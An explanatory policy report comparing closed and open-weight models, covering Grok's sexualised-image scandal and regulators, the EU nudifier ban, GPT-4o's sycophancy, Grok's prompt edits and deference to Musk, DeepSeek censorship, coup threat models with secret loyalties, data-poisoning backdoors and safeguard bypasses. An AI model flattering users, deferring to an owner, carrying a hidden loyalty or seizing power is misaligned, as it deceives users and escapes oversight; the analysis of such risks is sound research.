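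A bigger uncertainty is that CCDH did not examine the original photos or the users' requests, or determine whether the people shown had consented, as Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* points out. Some of the 3 million images may therefore show adults who edited pictures of themselves. That would lower the number of victims by an unknown amount, but it would not excuse the images of children.

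### What xAI restricted, and when

xAI limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical blocks against undressing people on 14 January. Because Grok is closed, the company could change the feature for everyone on X at once, as it had done with Grok's political answers in 2025. It took 11 days to impose the first limit, and CCDH's count covers about the same period.

The restrictions had gaps. X's promise to stop such edits of real people covered only places where they are illegal, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026). Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that the separate Grok app was still undressing people after X had restricted the feature. Reuters found that Grok continued to make sexualised images even when users said the people shown had not consented, according to *UK regulator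 reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026).

xAI could have put stronger safeguards in place before the launch. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. An outside estimate puts Grok's users at 83.5 million a month by the end of that year. A developer that keeps its model closed gains the power to monitor and restrict it, but it still has to pay people to do so.

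### Eleven months of investigations

Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and demanded an answer within four days. It opened a formal investigation on 12 January and kept it open after X announced its new blocks (Ofcom, 2026). If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its global revenue, and in severe cases a court can block the site in the UK (The Decoder, *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*).

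By 14 October, Ofcom had gathered extensive evidence and was deciding whether X had broken the law. It had not yet issued a provisional view. If it issues one, X will be able to respond before the final decision. Ofcom had stopped pursuing X's age checks for pornography after X changed them, and was concentrating on illegal content and how X handles complaints.

The UK investigation concerns how the platform X dealt with illegal images. Ofcom could not investigate how people created images in the separate Grok service, because the Online Safety Act does not fully cover chatbots. But Ofcom could still contact the company behind the service, xAI (since renamed SpaceXAI), and doing so led to changes that the law did not clearly require. xAI blocked the service from producing images of real people in revealing clothes, and later stopped people with UK internet addresses from making or viewing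 pornography there.

The European Commission ordered X in January to keep all its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. It is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. It had not decided the case by 3 December. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child abuse images as a low risk. She argues that Grok is either part of X or a system closely related to it, so X had to assess it. If the Commission rejects that reading, a platform could avoid responsibility for a model built into its own service by treating the model as a separate product.

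Ireland's Data Protection Commission also began a formal inquiry into X, according to The Journal's *EU ban on AI apps that can generate fake nude images*. *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, mentions parallel inquiries in California and by the UK's Information Commissioner. French prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise X's value, according to a March Le Monde report cited by Vergnolle. In US court, xAI also faces unproven allegations that it trained Grok on child abuse images and left out industry-standard safeguards.

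Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January without waiting for an investigation to finish. A government can block a closed service because everyone reaches the model through the same few internet addresses.

### From a published model to an undressing website

Since 2022, people have been able to make such images without any company's permission. That year Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, a model that turns written descriptions into pictures, and other developers followed with stronger ones. Modifiers fine-tuned these models for particular styles, faces or sexual content. Many publish only a small file of adjustments that works with the original model, so one model can have thousands of variants made by people its developer doesn't know.

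Sharing sites make the variants easy to find. In July 2026, AI Forensics reported on one such site, Hugging Face. Seven of nine leading image tools there would undress a woman in response to a plain request, according to *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026). Only 3% had any moderation, though that figure must cover more than those nine tools.

Payment companies have some influence over what such sites offer. In 2025 Civitai, a large site for sharing image models, banned models designed to depict real people under pressure from its payment processors. These companies can get a site to change its rules even though they cannot see or alter the models. They lose that influence when people move the files to a site that does not need their services.

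Most people who want a photo digitally undressed use "nudifier" websites instead of installing a model. The sites' operators run a model for them or send the photo to another host. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that the ten most visited sites together had more than 38 million visits in October, including 6.3 million from the EU. These figures don't show whether the sites or Grok caused more harm, because they count visits and the Grok estimates count images.

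Mantzarlis and his co-author found that at least two of the sites sent photos to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba. It is unclear what the other eight use, or who hosts the model for those two, so Alibaba may know no more about the pictures than Stability AI knows about private copies of Stable Diffusion. The sites' operators could see what people upload and could close their own sites. They also depend on mainstream companies, including Cloudflare and Google, and the investigation found advertisements on Meta for the platform behind one site.

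The resulting images spread to many places. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for such material. They report that 50 members, 46 of them women, appear in deepfake pornography or are associated with it. Eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated images that were still online. "Associated" is a broad category that includes 22 members whose biography or portrait was placed next to a link to a nudifier, as well as cases that were only search results for a member's name.

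Shultz and colleagues conclude that most of the harm occurs on small sites, often based outside the EU, whereas the strongest duties in the Digital Services Act apply only to the largest platforms. Euronews (2026) reports that AI-made child abuse imagery has risen by 26,385% since 2024. This figure is hard to interpret because a rise that large usually means the starting number was very small, and it does not separate images made with open-weight models from those made with closed ones.

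### The EU ban on tools made for this purpose

On 2 December 2026 the EU began to apply a ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban is in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act. According to the regulation's explanatory text, a provider may not put a system on the market if it is intended to make such material, or if it foreseeably and repeatedly does so and lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

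The second rule would have covered Grok as it worked in early January, had it applied then. It also covers general image models, but a developer does not break it merely because someone finds a way to misuse a model. Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably reduce misuse, including attempts to bypass them "without significant technical modification".

This divides responsibility among several parties. In an invented example, a developer publishes an image model that refuses to undress people in photos. A modifier retrains it to comply and posts the new version, a company puts that version on a website, and a customer uploads a classmate's photo.

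| Party | Probable position under the ban |
|---|---|
| Developer of the original model | Not in breach, if the safeguards were adequate and removing them took significant technical work |
| Modifier | In breach, if the posted version counts as an AI system placed on the EU market, because its purpose is to undress people |
| Company running the website | In breach, for the same reason |
| Customer | In breach if they count as a "deployer", the AI Act's term for an organisation or person using a system |

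The ban is least certain to cover customers. The Journal says it applies to anyone who uses such apps for this purpose, but the AI Act's 2024 definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. Prosecutors may therefore have to rely on criminal law, which the regulation leaves in place.

In April, while legislators were still negotiating the law, the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch (2026) argued that open-source providers who take proper precautions should not be liable when others misuse their systems. In October, three months after the EU adopted the regulation, Shultz and colleagues recommended that the ban also cover the misuse of open-weight models. The regulation already meets much of both demands, because it exempts careful developers but can still apply to people who build an undressing service from their models. However, it will work badly if removing a model's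 refusals is so easy that authorities cannot agree on whether the change was "significant".

The regulation also expects different things of open and closed providers after release. One that keeps control of its system, for example through a website, may have to monitor and report misuse. When someone gets round the safeguards, the corrective measures must be reasonable for the way the provider released the system, and the text mentions open-source releases as an example. This is fair, because nobody can repair a stranger's private copy. But it means that a developer of open weights meets most of its responsibility, or fails to, before publication. (The AI Act has separate duties for providers of general-purpose models.)

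Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* criticised the drafts for not explaining which safeguards would be enough. The final text lists examples, such as refusal training and filters. The Commission's guidelines are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027, so providers have to obey the ban before they know exactly how the Commission will interpret it. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

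On the morning the ban took effect, nine of the ten most visited nudifier sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy. Most relied on users to tick a box saying they had consent. Mantzarlis and his co-author tested all ten with an AI-generated picture to avoid using a real person's photo. None rejected it for its content, and six returned a nude image for free. Since the picture showed no real person, these results don't prove that the sites broke the law. The researchers suggest letting regulators see how the sites process uploads, or allowing tests with photos donated for the purpose.

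The European Commission first turned to companies it could easily reach. It asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they keep nudifiers off their services, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. This pressure can make nudifier sites harder to find and less profitable, but it does not stop someone who runs a model at home.

### Is a closed service easier to hold responsible?

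The Grok affair supports part of this claim. Everyone knew which company to approach, and the company introduced two rounds of restrictions within 16 days of the launch. When a nudifier site closes, its customers can move to another site that uses the same model or a similar one.

But the restrictions came after Grok had produced millions of sexualised images. Much of that number was due to X's reach. An open-weight model built into the same social network could have spread images just as fast, and a closed model without a network would have spread far fewer. The scale is therefore evidence about the effect of putting an image editor inside a large platform, and only weak evidence about closed weights.

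Regulators knew which company to investigate, but eleven months after the flood of images began, neither Ofcom nor the Commission had decided whether X broke the law. The changes to Grok came from public pressure and talks with regulators, which both depend on a company wanting to keep operating openly in the countries concerned. An anonymous operator abroad has less reason to cooperate. If authorities can identify such an operator, the EU ban gives them a clearer case against it than they had against X.

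Someone whose picture is already circulating may care more about its removal than about who made the model. Particle.news reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample remained accessible after X's restrictions. Under new US and UK rules, platforms have 48 hours to remove intimate images made without consent, whichever model produced them. The EU's rules set no fixed deadline. In September Ofcom warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of such images.

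## One change for every user: Grok, GPT-4o and the re-trained DeepSeek R1

The developer of a closed model can change how it discusses politics or responds to requests for advice, and the change reaches every user, as xAI's limits on Grok's image editing did. In 2025, OpenAI and xAI each made changes that they had to undo within days. DeepSeek built political restrictions into its R1 model but published the weights, so another company could retrain the model and offer an alternative.

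### How GPT-4o came to flatter its users

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was *sycophantic*, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI treated this as a safety problem, partly because many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

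The fault arose in post-training. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them on qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery.

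In a hypothetical example, a user asks a model about a plan to put all their savings into a doubtful business. The model can answer candidly or flatter them.

| Answer | Main signal | User ratings | Total, main signal only | Total, user ratings count for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.66 |

In the last column, the main signal still rewards candour more than flattery, but training overall now favours flattery. OpenAI has not published the proportions it actually used. Its early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, caused the damage together.

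OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it. But no test before launch measured sycophancy, and the user trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that had gone into training, so it was poorly suited to revealing the problem. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because users had liked it, and later called that the wrong decision.

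By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company then promised to test for sycophancy, to treat personality problems as a reason to block a launch, and to announce even subtle updates. It had said little about this update, so users who noticed that ChatGPT had become oddly enthusiastic had no good way to find out why.

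### Two changes to Grok's instructions

Retraining GPT-4o took a team and a round of tests, but changing Grok in May 2025 took only an edit to its system prompt. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone altered the instructions of the Grok account on X, and the bot began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said the edit violated company policy by directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company did not disclose who made the edit, according to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025), but it admitted that this person had bypassed its review process.

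Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some of its sources. After the May incident, the company promised stricter reviews and a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where anyone could read and criticise them.

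On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* notes that Musk had advertised an improved Grok days earlier. xAI blamed outdated code in an apology printed in iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), saying the code had been active for 16 hours and had made Grok susceptible to extremist posts by X users. The code was separate from the underlying language model. Dataconomy (2025) reported that it included instructions to "tell it like it is" and to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering. xAI froze the account on 8 July and restored it that Saturday, after removing the code.

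A new model, Grok 4, then showed a less obvious fault when users asked for its opinion. It reasoned that an AI has none and searched for what Musk or xAI had said on the subject. xAI said nobody had told the model to do this. The company added a line to the system prompt requiring Grok to rely on its own analysis. It also published the edit, so Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, could link to the exact change.

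xAI's May promise to publish its prompts had some value, since outsiders could see what the company had changed and judge whether it was enough. It didn't prevent the July posts, though. A published prompt covers only one part of the system, and outsiders cannot confirm that the text on GitHub is the text that is running. For both incidents, the public has only xAI's explanation of the cause.

### DeepSeek's restrictions and Perplexity's version

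DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and the model avoided many political questions or gave official answers to them. *R1dacted* (2025) examined copies of R1 that ran locally, where any filters on DeepSeek's servers would not apply, and found the censorship in the model itself, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*. China Media Project's *DeepSeeking Truth* (2025) compared DeepSeek's app, a copy on Hugging Face's servers and a smaller version on the researchers' own computers. It found that all three gave answers that steered users towards official positions.

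US government testers then found that the three DeepSeek models they tested, including R1, repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The announcement is hardly neutral, since it quotes the US commerce secretary as saying that American AI "dominates", but independent researchers had found the same tendency.

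The result also depends on the language of the question. In NIST's later *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, answers from Moonshot AI's model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. R1-0528, DeepSeek's May 2025 update, scored about the same as Kimi in Chinese, and CAISI called it the most censored Chinese model it had tested. A company that checked such a model only in English could miss much of the problem.

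R1-0528 was more restrictive than the first R1. In China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025), the older model discussed sensitive questions at length, while the newer one more often gave short, evasive answers that resembled official statements. DeepSeek could make the update the standard in its own app, but anyone who preferred the January version could keep running it, whereas ChatGPT's users could not keep the earlier GPT-4o when OpenAI updated it in April.

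They could also change it. In February 2025, the American search company Perplexity published *R1 1776*, a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer political questions. According to eWeek, Perplexity had said that it could not use R1's reasoning ability without first reducing the model's bias and censorship. It identified about 300 censored topics and used 40,000 prompts about them, in several languages, to retrain the model. DeepSeek could not prevent this, and Perplexity published the new weights for others to alter in turn.

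Perplexity tested the re-trained model on more than 1,000 sensitive questions, with people and language models judging whether its answers were evasive. *R1 1776*, the page that accompanies the weights, says that in the company's own tests the model answered such questions fully and performed as well as the original in mathematics and reasoning.

Independent evidence is more mixed. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) presents an automated search for subjects that a model refuses to discuss. The researchers applied it to smaller, 70-billion-weight versions of both models. DeepSeek's version sometimes stopped reasoning as soon as it started, and this often accompanied refusals on particular subjects. Perplexity's uncompressed version resisted the search, but refusals in line with the party's positions came back when the researchers compressed it by storing each weight less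 precisely.

This matters to ordinary users because compression makes large models cheaper to run, and Perplexity's page lists 12 compressed versions of the full-sized R1 1776. Those versions may not have the same fault, but Perplexity's test results don't rule it out.

Removing refusals is also easier than removing a point of view. According to Lingua Sinica's *DeepSeek's Democratic Deficit*, the China Media Project found that even "uncensored" versions of DeepSeek's models still repeated Beijing's claims, such as those about the history of Taiwan. The criticism is of such versions in general, so it doesn't show how well R1 1776 worked. Perplexity also had to decide which topics counted as censored and which answers were accurate, so its users relied on Perplexity's judgement instead of DeepSeek's, though they could compare the two and reject both.

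That choice helps only people who know which model they are using. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence*, which tested China-linked models from ten companies, warns that Europeans could encounter Chinese government narratives in a chatbot without knowing where its model came from. In that case, the business that chose the model is best placed to test it or pick another.

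### Could a few controllers seize power?

OpenAI did not intend GPT-4o to flatter people, and the edit to Grok's prompt was so crude that users noticed it the same day. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers someone who changes a model on purpose and hides the change. It argues that advanced AI could let a very small group take control of a country.

A general who wants to overthrow a government has always needed soldiers to obey and officials to keep the state running, and many of them can refuse. The argument is that if AI systems could do that work, plotters would need fewer people to cooperate. A head of state might openly replace soldiers and civil servants with systems that obey only him.

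A developer's chief executive, or a few engineers, could act more quietly by building a *secret loyalty* into a model. The model would behave normally in tests and everyday use, then act in their interests when the opportunity came. If it helped to build later models, it might pass the loyalty on to them. Davidson and colleagues also worry that a small group could keep the most capable models to itself and use them for strategy, hacking or weapons design while nobody else had anything comparable.

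The incidents at xAI support one step in this argument, since one person got past the review process and changed what a widely used bot told the public. That is still very far from a coup, which would require systems much more capable than Grok was in 2025 and much more deeply embedded in armies and governments. Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions are a different case, because apparently nobody planned for the model to defer to its owner.

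Publishing weights would make exclusive access to a model harder to maintain. A government and its opponents could use the same model, and no single company could withdraw it. However, people plotting a coup could also download the model and train it to be loyal to them, with no developer watching. An army or ministry could afford hardware that most of its critics could not. The developer of a closed model could cut off a customer it noticed planning a coup, as Anthropic did with the hackers of GTG-1002.

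Monitoring by a closed developer can help stop plotters outside the company, but not the people who run it or a government that can give it orders. Open weights offer some protection against those insiders, but only if the published models are nearly as capable as the ones the insiders keep. A lag of four months might be long enough to weaken that protection. Competition between several closed developers could also prevent any one of them from gaining a decisive lead.

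A participant in an online discussion of the report points out that people attempting such a coup would have to trust their AI systems with great power and would have few humans to keep those systems in check. This might make it easy for a misaligned system to take power for itself.

### Why a download does not reveal a planted behaviour

Anyone can inspect a model's published weights, but this does not solve the problem of secret loyalties, because no single number in the file stands for a rule such as "obey this person". Researchers can run the model, watch its internal activity and alter parts of it, but they cannot find a secret loyalty by reading the weights as a programmer reads code.

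Testing has a similar limit. A *backdoor* is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as the special word in some of Betley and colleagues' experiments. If the trigger could be any string of ten lowercase letters, there would be about 141 trillion possibilities. A tester who tried a million every second would need more than four years to try them all.

Someone outside the developer can plant a backdoor in a model, because developers collect much of their training text from the public internet, where anyone can post. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published a study of how much harmful text a backdoor would take. They trained models of four sizes from scratch and added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training text that taught the model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase.

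The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, about 420,000 tokens in total, but not reliably with 100. The number of documents needed stayed roughly constant in this experiment, so the required share of the training data fell as the models grew. Researchers had often assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to corrupt.

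| Weights in the model | Approximate training tokens | Share taken up by the 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

Producing gibberish is a nuisance, but a loyalty that leads a model to recognise an opportunity and act on it would be far more complicated. The study doesn't show that 250 documents could create one, or that the pattern holds for the largest models. An attacker would also have to get the documents into the training set, and later training might weaken the effect. A developer's own staff face fewer of these obstacles because they choose the data.

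Better access does help investigators. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a concealed aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data succeeded. The fourth could only send the model requests, as an ordinary customer would, and failed.

This is good evidence for giving auditors more than chat access, but weaker evidence in favour of open-weight models. The successful teams also had the training data, which DeepSeek did not publish with R1. A closed developer can give an outside auditor both the weights and the training data, though it also chooses the auditor.

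### Published rules and outside checks

Davidson and colleagues want developers to set clear rules against helping anyone seize power, and to have models audited for secret loyalties. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, a statement of how the model should behave. It forbids Claude to help any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate power, even if Anthropic asks.

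A public rule like this gives employees and outsiders a definite standard to hold the company to. But the constitution covers only the general-access Claude models, and Anthropic says it has some specialised models that do not fully fit it. *AI-enabled coups* traces the danger largely to systems that the public never uses, so a rule for public models leaves out some of the most important cases.

A company can also publish a rule that its models don't follow. OpenAI acknowledged this in its 2026 account of its Model Spec, and the April update to GPT-4o had already broken the Spec's rule against sycophancy. Outsiders can check for such failures at scale. In *SpecEval* (2025), Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements in the developers' guidelines. They reported compliance gaps of up to 20%, using the developers' own models as judges.

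Checks like this work on closed models because they need only questions and answers, and they could have caught GPT-4o's flattery before launch. They would probably miss a loyalty that stayed dormant until triggered. Finding one would take the kind of access Anthropic gave its three successful teams, and the auditors would have to confirm that the model they examined was the one the developer was running. They would have to check again after a later edit to the system prompt, like the one at xAI in May 2025.

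## The US government and Claude: switching off a closed model

A government can control a closed model without having its weights, because it can give orders to the company that runs it. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both for every customer, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

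Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against hacking and other misuse. It gave a limited group access to Mythos 5, which lacks some of those safeguards.

### A private letter from the Commerce Department

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the order in a letter that his department did not publish. Outsiders know its wording only from Anthropic and from a copy that Bloomberg News saw. According to Bloomberg's story, carried by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. He threatened civil and criminal penalties. He cited laws on exporting civilian technology with intelligence uses, but did not explain why these two models needed restricting.

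The legal basis was most likely the 2018 law that governs exports of goods with both civilian and military uses, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). That law lets the department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular activity. The department has fairly regularly sent such notices to exporters of chips and chip-making equipment to restrict sales to particular customers in China. An order covering every foreign national in the world was new. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

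US export rules also treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export. The order therefore covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including those who worked at Anthropic.

Anthropic said only that it had cut off everyone "to ensure compliance". A narrower cut would have been difficult, because many requests reach a model through other companies' software. If an American hospital uses a scheduling program that sends questions to Fable 5, Anthropic might see only the software supplier's account, not the Canadian nurse who typed the question. Checking the nationality of everyone using such software would have taken time that the order apparently did not allow.

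### How dangerous was the bypass?

According to MLex (2026), Anthropic later said the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The administration feared that hostile users could do the same. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that officials were particularly worried about military and intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia.

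In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, Anthropic said it had received only spoken evidence. It had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique revealed a few minor, already known software flaws, and it found that other public models could discover them without any bypass. Anthropic also said that before the launch, testers from the US government, AISI and private organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a bypass that worked broadly. It argued that if a narrow bypass justified a recall, no leading developer could release a new model.

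This argument about marginal risk is a good one if Anthropic described the bypass correctly. But the company had an obvious interest in calling the flaw minor, and the government published no evidence that outsiders could use to check the description. Anthropic also conceded that someone would probably find a broad bypass eventually, so officials could reasonably treat a narrow one as a warning. They had apparently tried persuasion too. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

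### The terms for restoring access

Anthropic spent much of June arguing its case in Washington. On 26 June, Lutnick let it restore Mythos 5 to a selected group of what Bove says were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. So the version with weaker safeguards came back first. The government evidently trusted a list of approved users more than it trusted Fable 5's refusals and filters.

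Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June in another letter, which Reuters saw. Sobhan reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to report malicious activity to the government, and to cooperate on protocols for Fable, Mythos and future models. Because they cover future models, these terms go well beyond the reported bypass. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

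The government kept some influence even without the licence requirement. Anthropic said it would give officials new models to test before release. It brought Fable 5 back worldwide. According to MLex, however, the company described Mythos 5 as cleared for US organisations and planned to coordinate with the government before offering the model to more partners, including those abroad.

At the government's request, and without a public confrontation, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners and delayed the full launch. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on 26 June that the process wasn't quite what the company considered optimal. Earlier that month, President Trump had signed an executive order that allowed developers to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days to examine leading models before trusted partners received them. OpenAI could in principle have refused the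 request, but the government had switched off a competitor's best models two weeks earlier.

### Why nobody could recall GLM-5.2

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days after the order to Anthropic. (Some accounts date the release to 13 June.) Anthropic could obey its order within hours because it controlled all access to Fable 5. Z.ai could have closed its own service, but it had no control over copies of GLM-5.2 that people had already downloaded.

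Export controls also fit poorly, because they restrict what an American company gives to foreigners, and GLM-5.2 came from China. The US government could still pressure several other parties.

| Who receives the order | What the order could stop | What would continue |
|---|---|---|
| A download site such as Hugging Face | New downloads from that site | Existing copies, and downloads from other sites |
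| An American company that hosts the model | That company's service | Hosts in other countries, and private use |
| A company that rents out processors | Use on its machines, if it can tell what customers run | Use on privately owned machines |
| Government contractors | Use in government work | Everyone else's use |

These measures would mostly affect people who obey the law. A hospital that used GLM-5.2 to look for security flaws in its own network would probably delete the model, while a criminal would keep it.

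The order to Anthropic still served a purpose despite GLM-5.2, which had caught up only with closed models from February. Anthropic was also still offering Claude Opus 4.8, which most customers who lost Fable 5 would have found a better substitute than GLM-5.2.

### The Pentagon's objection to Anthropic's limits

The Commerce Department acted because Fable 5's safeguards might be too weak. Earlier in the year the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had objected that Anthropic was restricting Claude too much.

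Judge Rita Lin set out the history, most of it undisputed, in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The department had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, since March 2025. Anthropic's terms allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

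Anthropic had far less control over Claude Gov than over Fable 5. The models ran on partners' platforms, and Anthropic couldn't see how the department used them or access them after deployment. One safeguard scored prompts for risk, but it couldn't block anything, and Anthropic couldn't read the scores. The two limits were contractual promises, which Anthropic had no technical means to enforce.

In autumn 2025, the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible.

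Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's representatives on 24 February 2026. He called their concerns understandable, but said the department had other suppliers who had never raised them and who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare the company a *supply-chain risk*, a label meant for suppliers whose products could endanger government systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.

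Hegseth made a formal determination on 3 March. His department then ordered the removal of all Anthropic products from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defence work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws.

### One dispute, two rulings

| | District court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
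|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |
| State of the designation | Permanently barred | In force |

Lin found the government's evidence slim. Its entire rationale was a four-page memorandum written after two of the three actions Anthropic was challenging. The government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could access deployed models, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Its remaining argument was that it distrusted Anthropic because of the company's public criticism. Lin ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had failed to give it a fair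 process beforehand. She left the department free to choose another supplier.

The appeals court focused on what Anthropic can do before a model reaches the department. Under the 2018 law, a product is a risk if someone may sabotage it or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks is manipulation, whatever the motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department could reasonably worry that a critical defence system running on Claude might "fail to engage", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. He also cited a disagreement over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas military operation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that Congress aimed the law at threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not at an American company that openly builds safety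 limits into its product.

The law firm analysis *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) objects that the majority relied partly on refusals that Anthropic had since resolved. In an example the government raised in California, the US public health agency had been using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic helped fix the problem once it knew.

Katsas's worry is a sound reason for a military not to buy Claude, because an army needs to know about any trained refusal before combat. But the same worry applies to any model that another company trained, and Anthropic had stated its two limits openly. The ruling also affects other suppliers, because most developers train their models to refuse something. Seventeen former national security officials asked the court to reconsider. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic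 Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they argued that no company can keep a promise of safe development if any safeguard the department dislikes can lead to a designation.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. Contractors have to follow the designation until a court or the government changes it.

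### Developer, customer or state

Lin had summarised the disagreement in March, in the *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic insisted that the government agree not to use Claude for the two purposes, while the department insisted that it, not a private company, must decide which functions are safe for its AI tools to perform.

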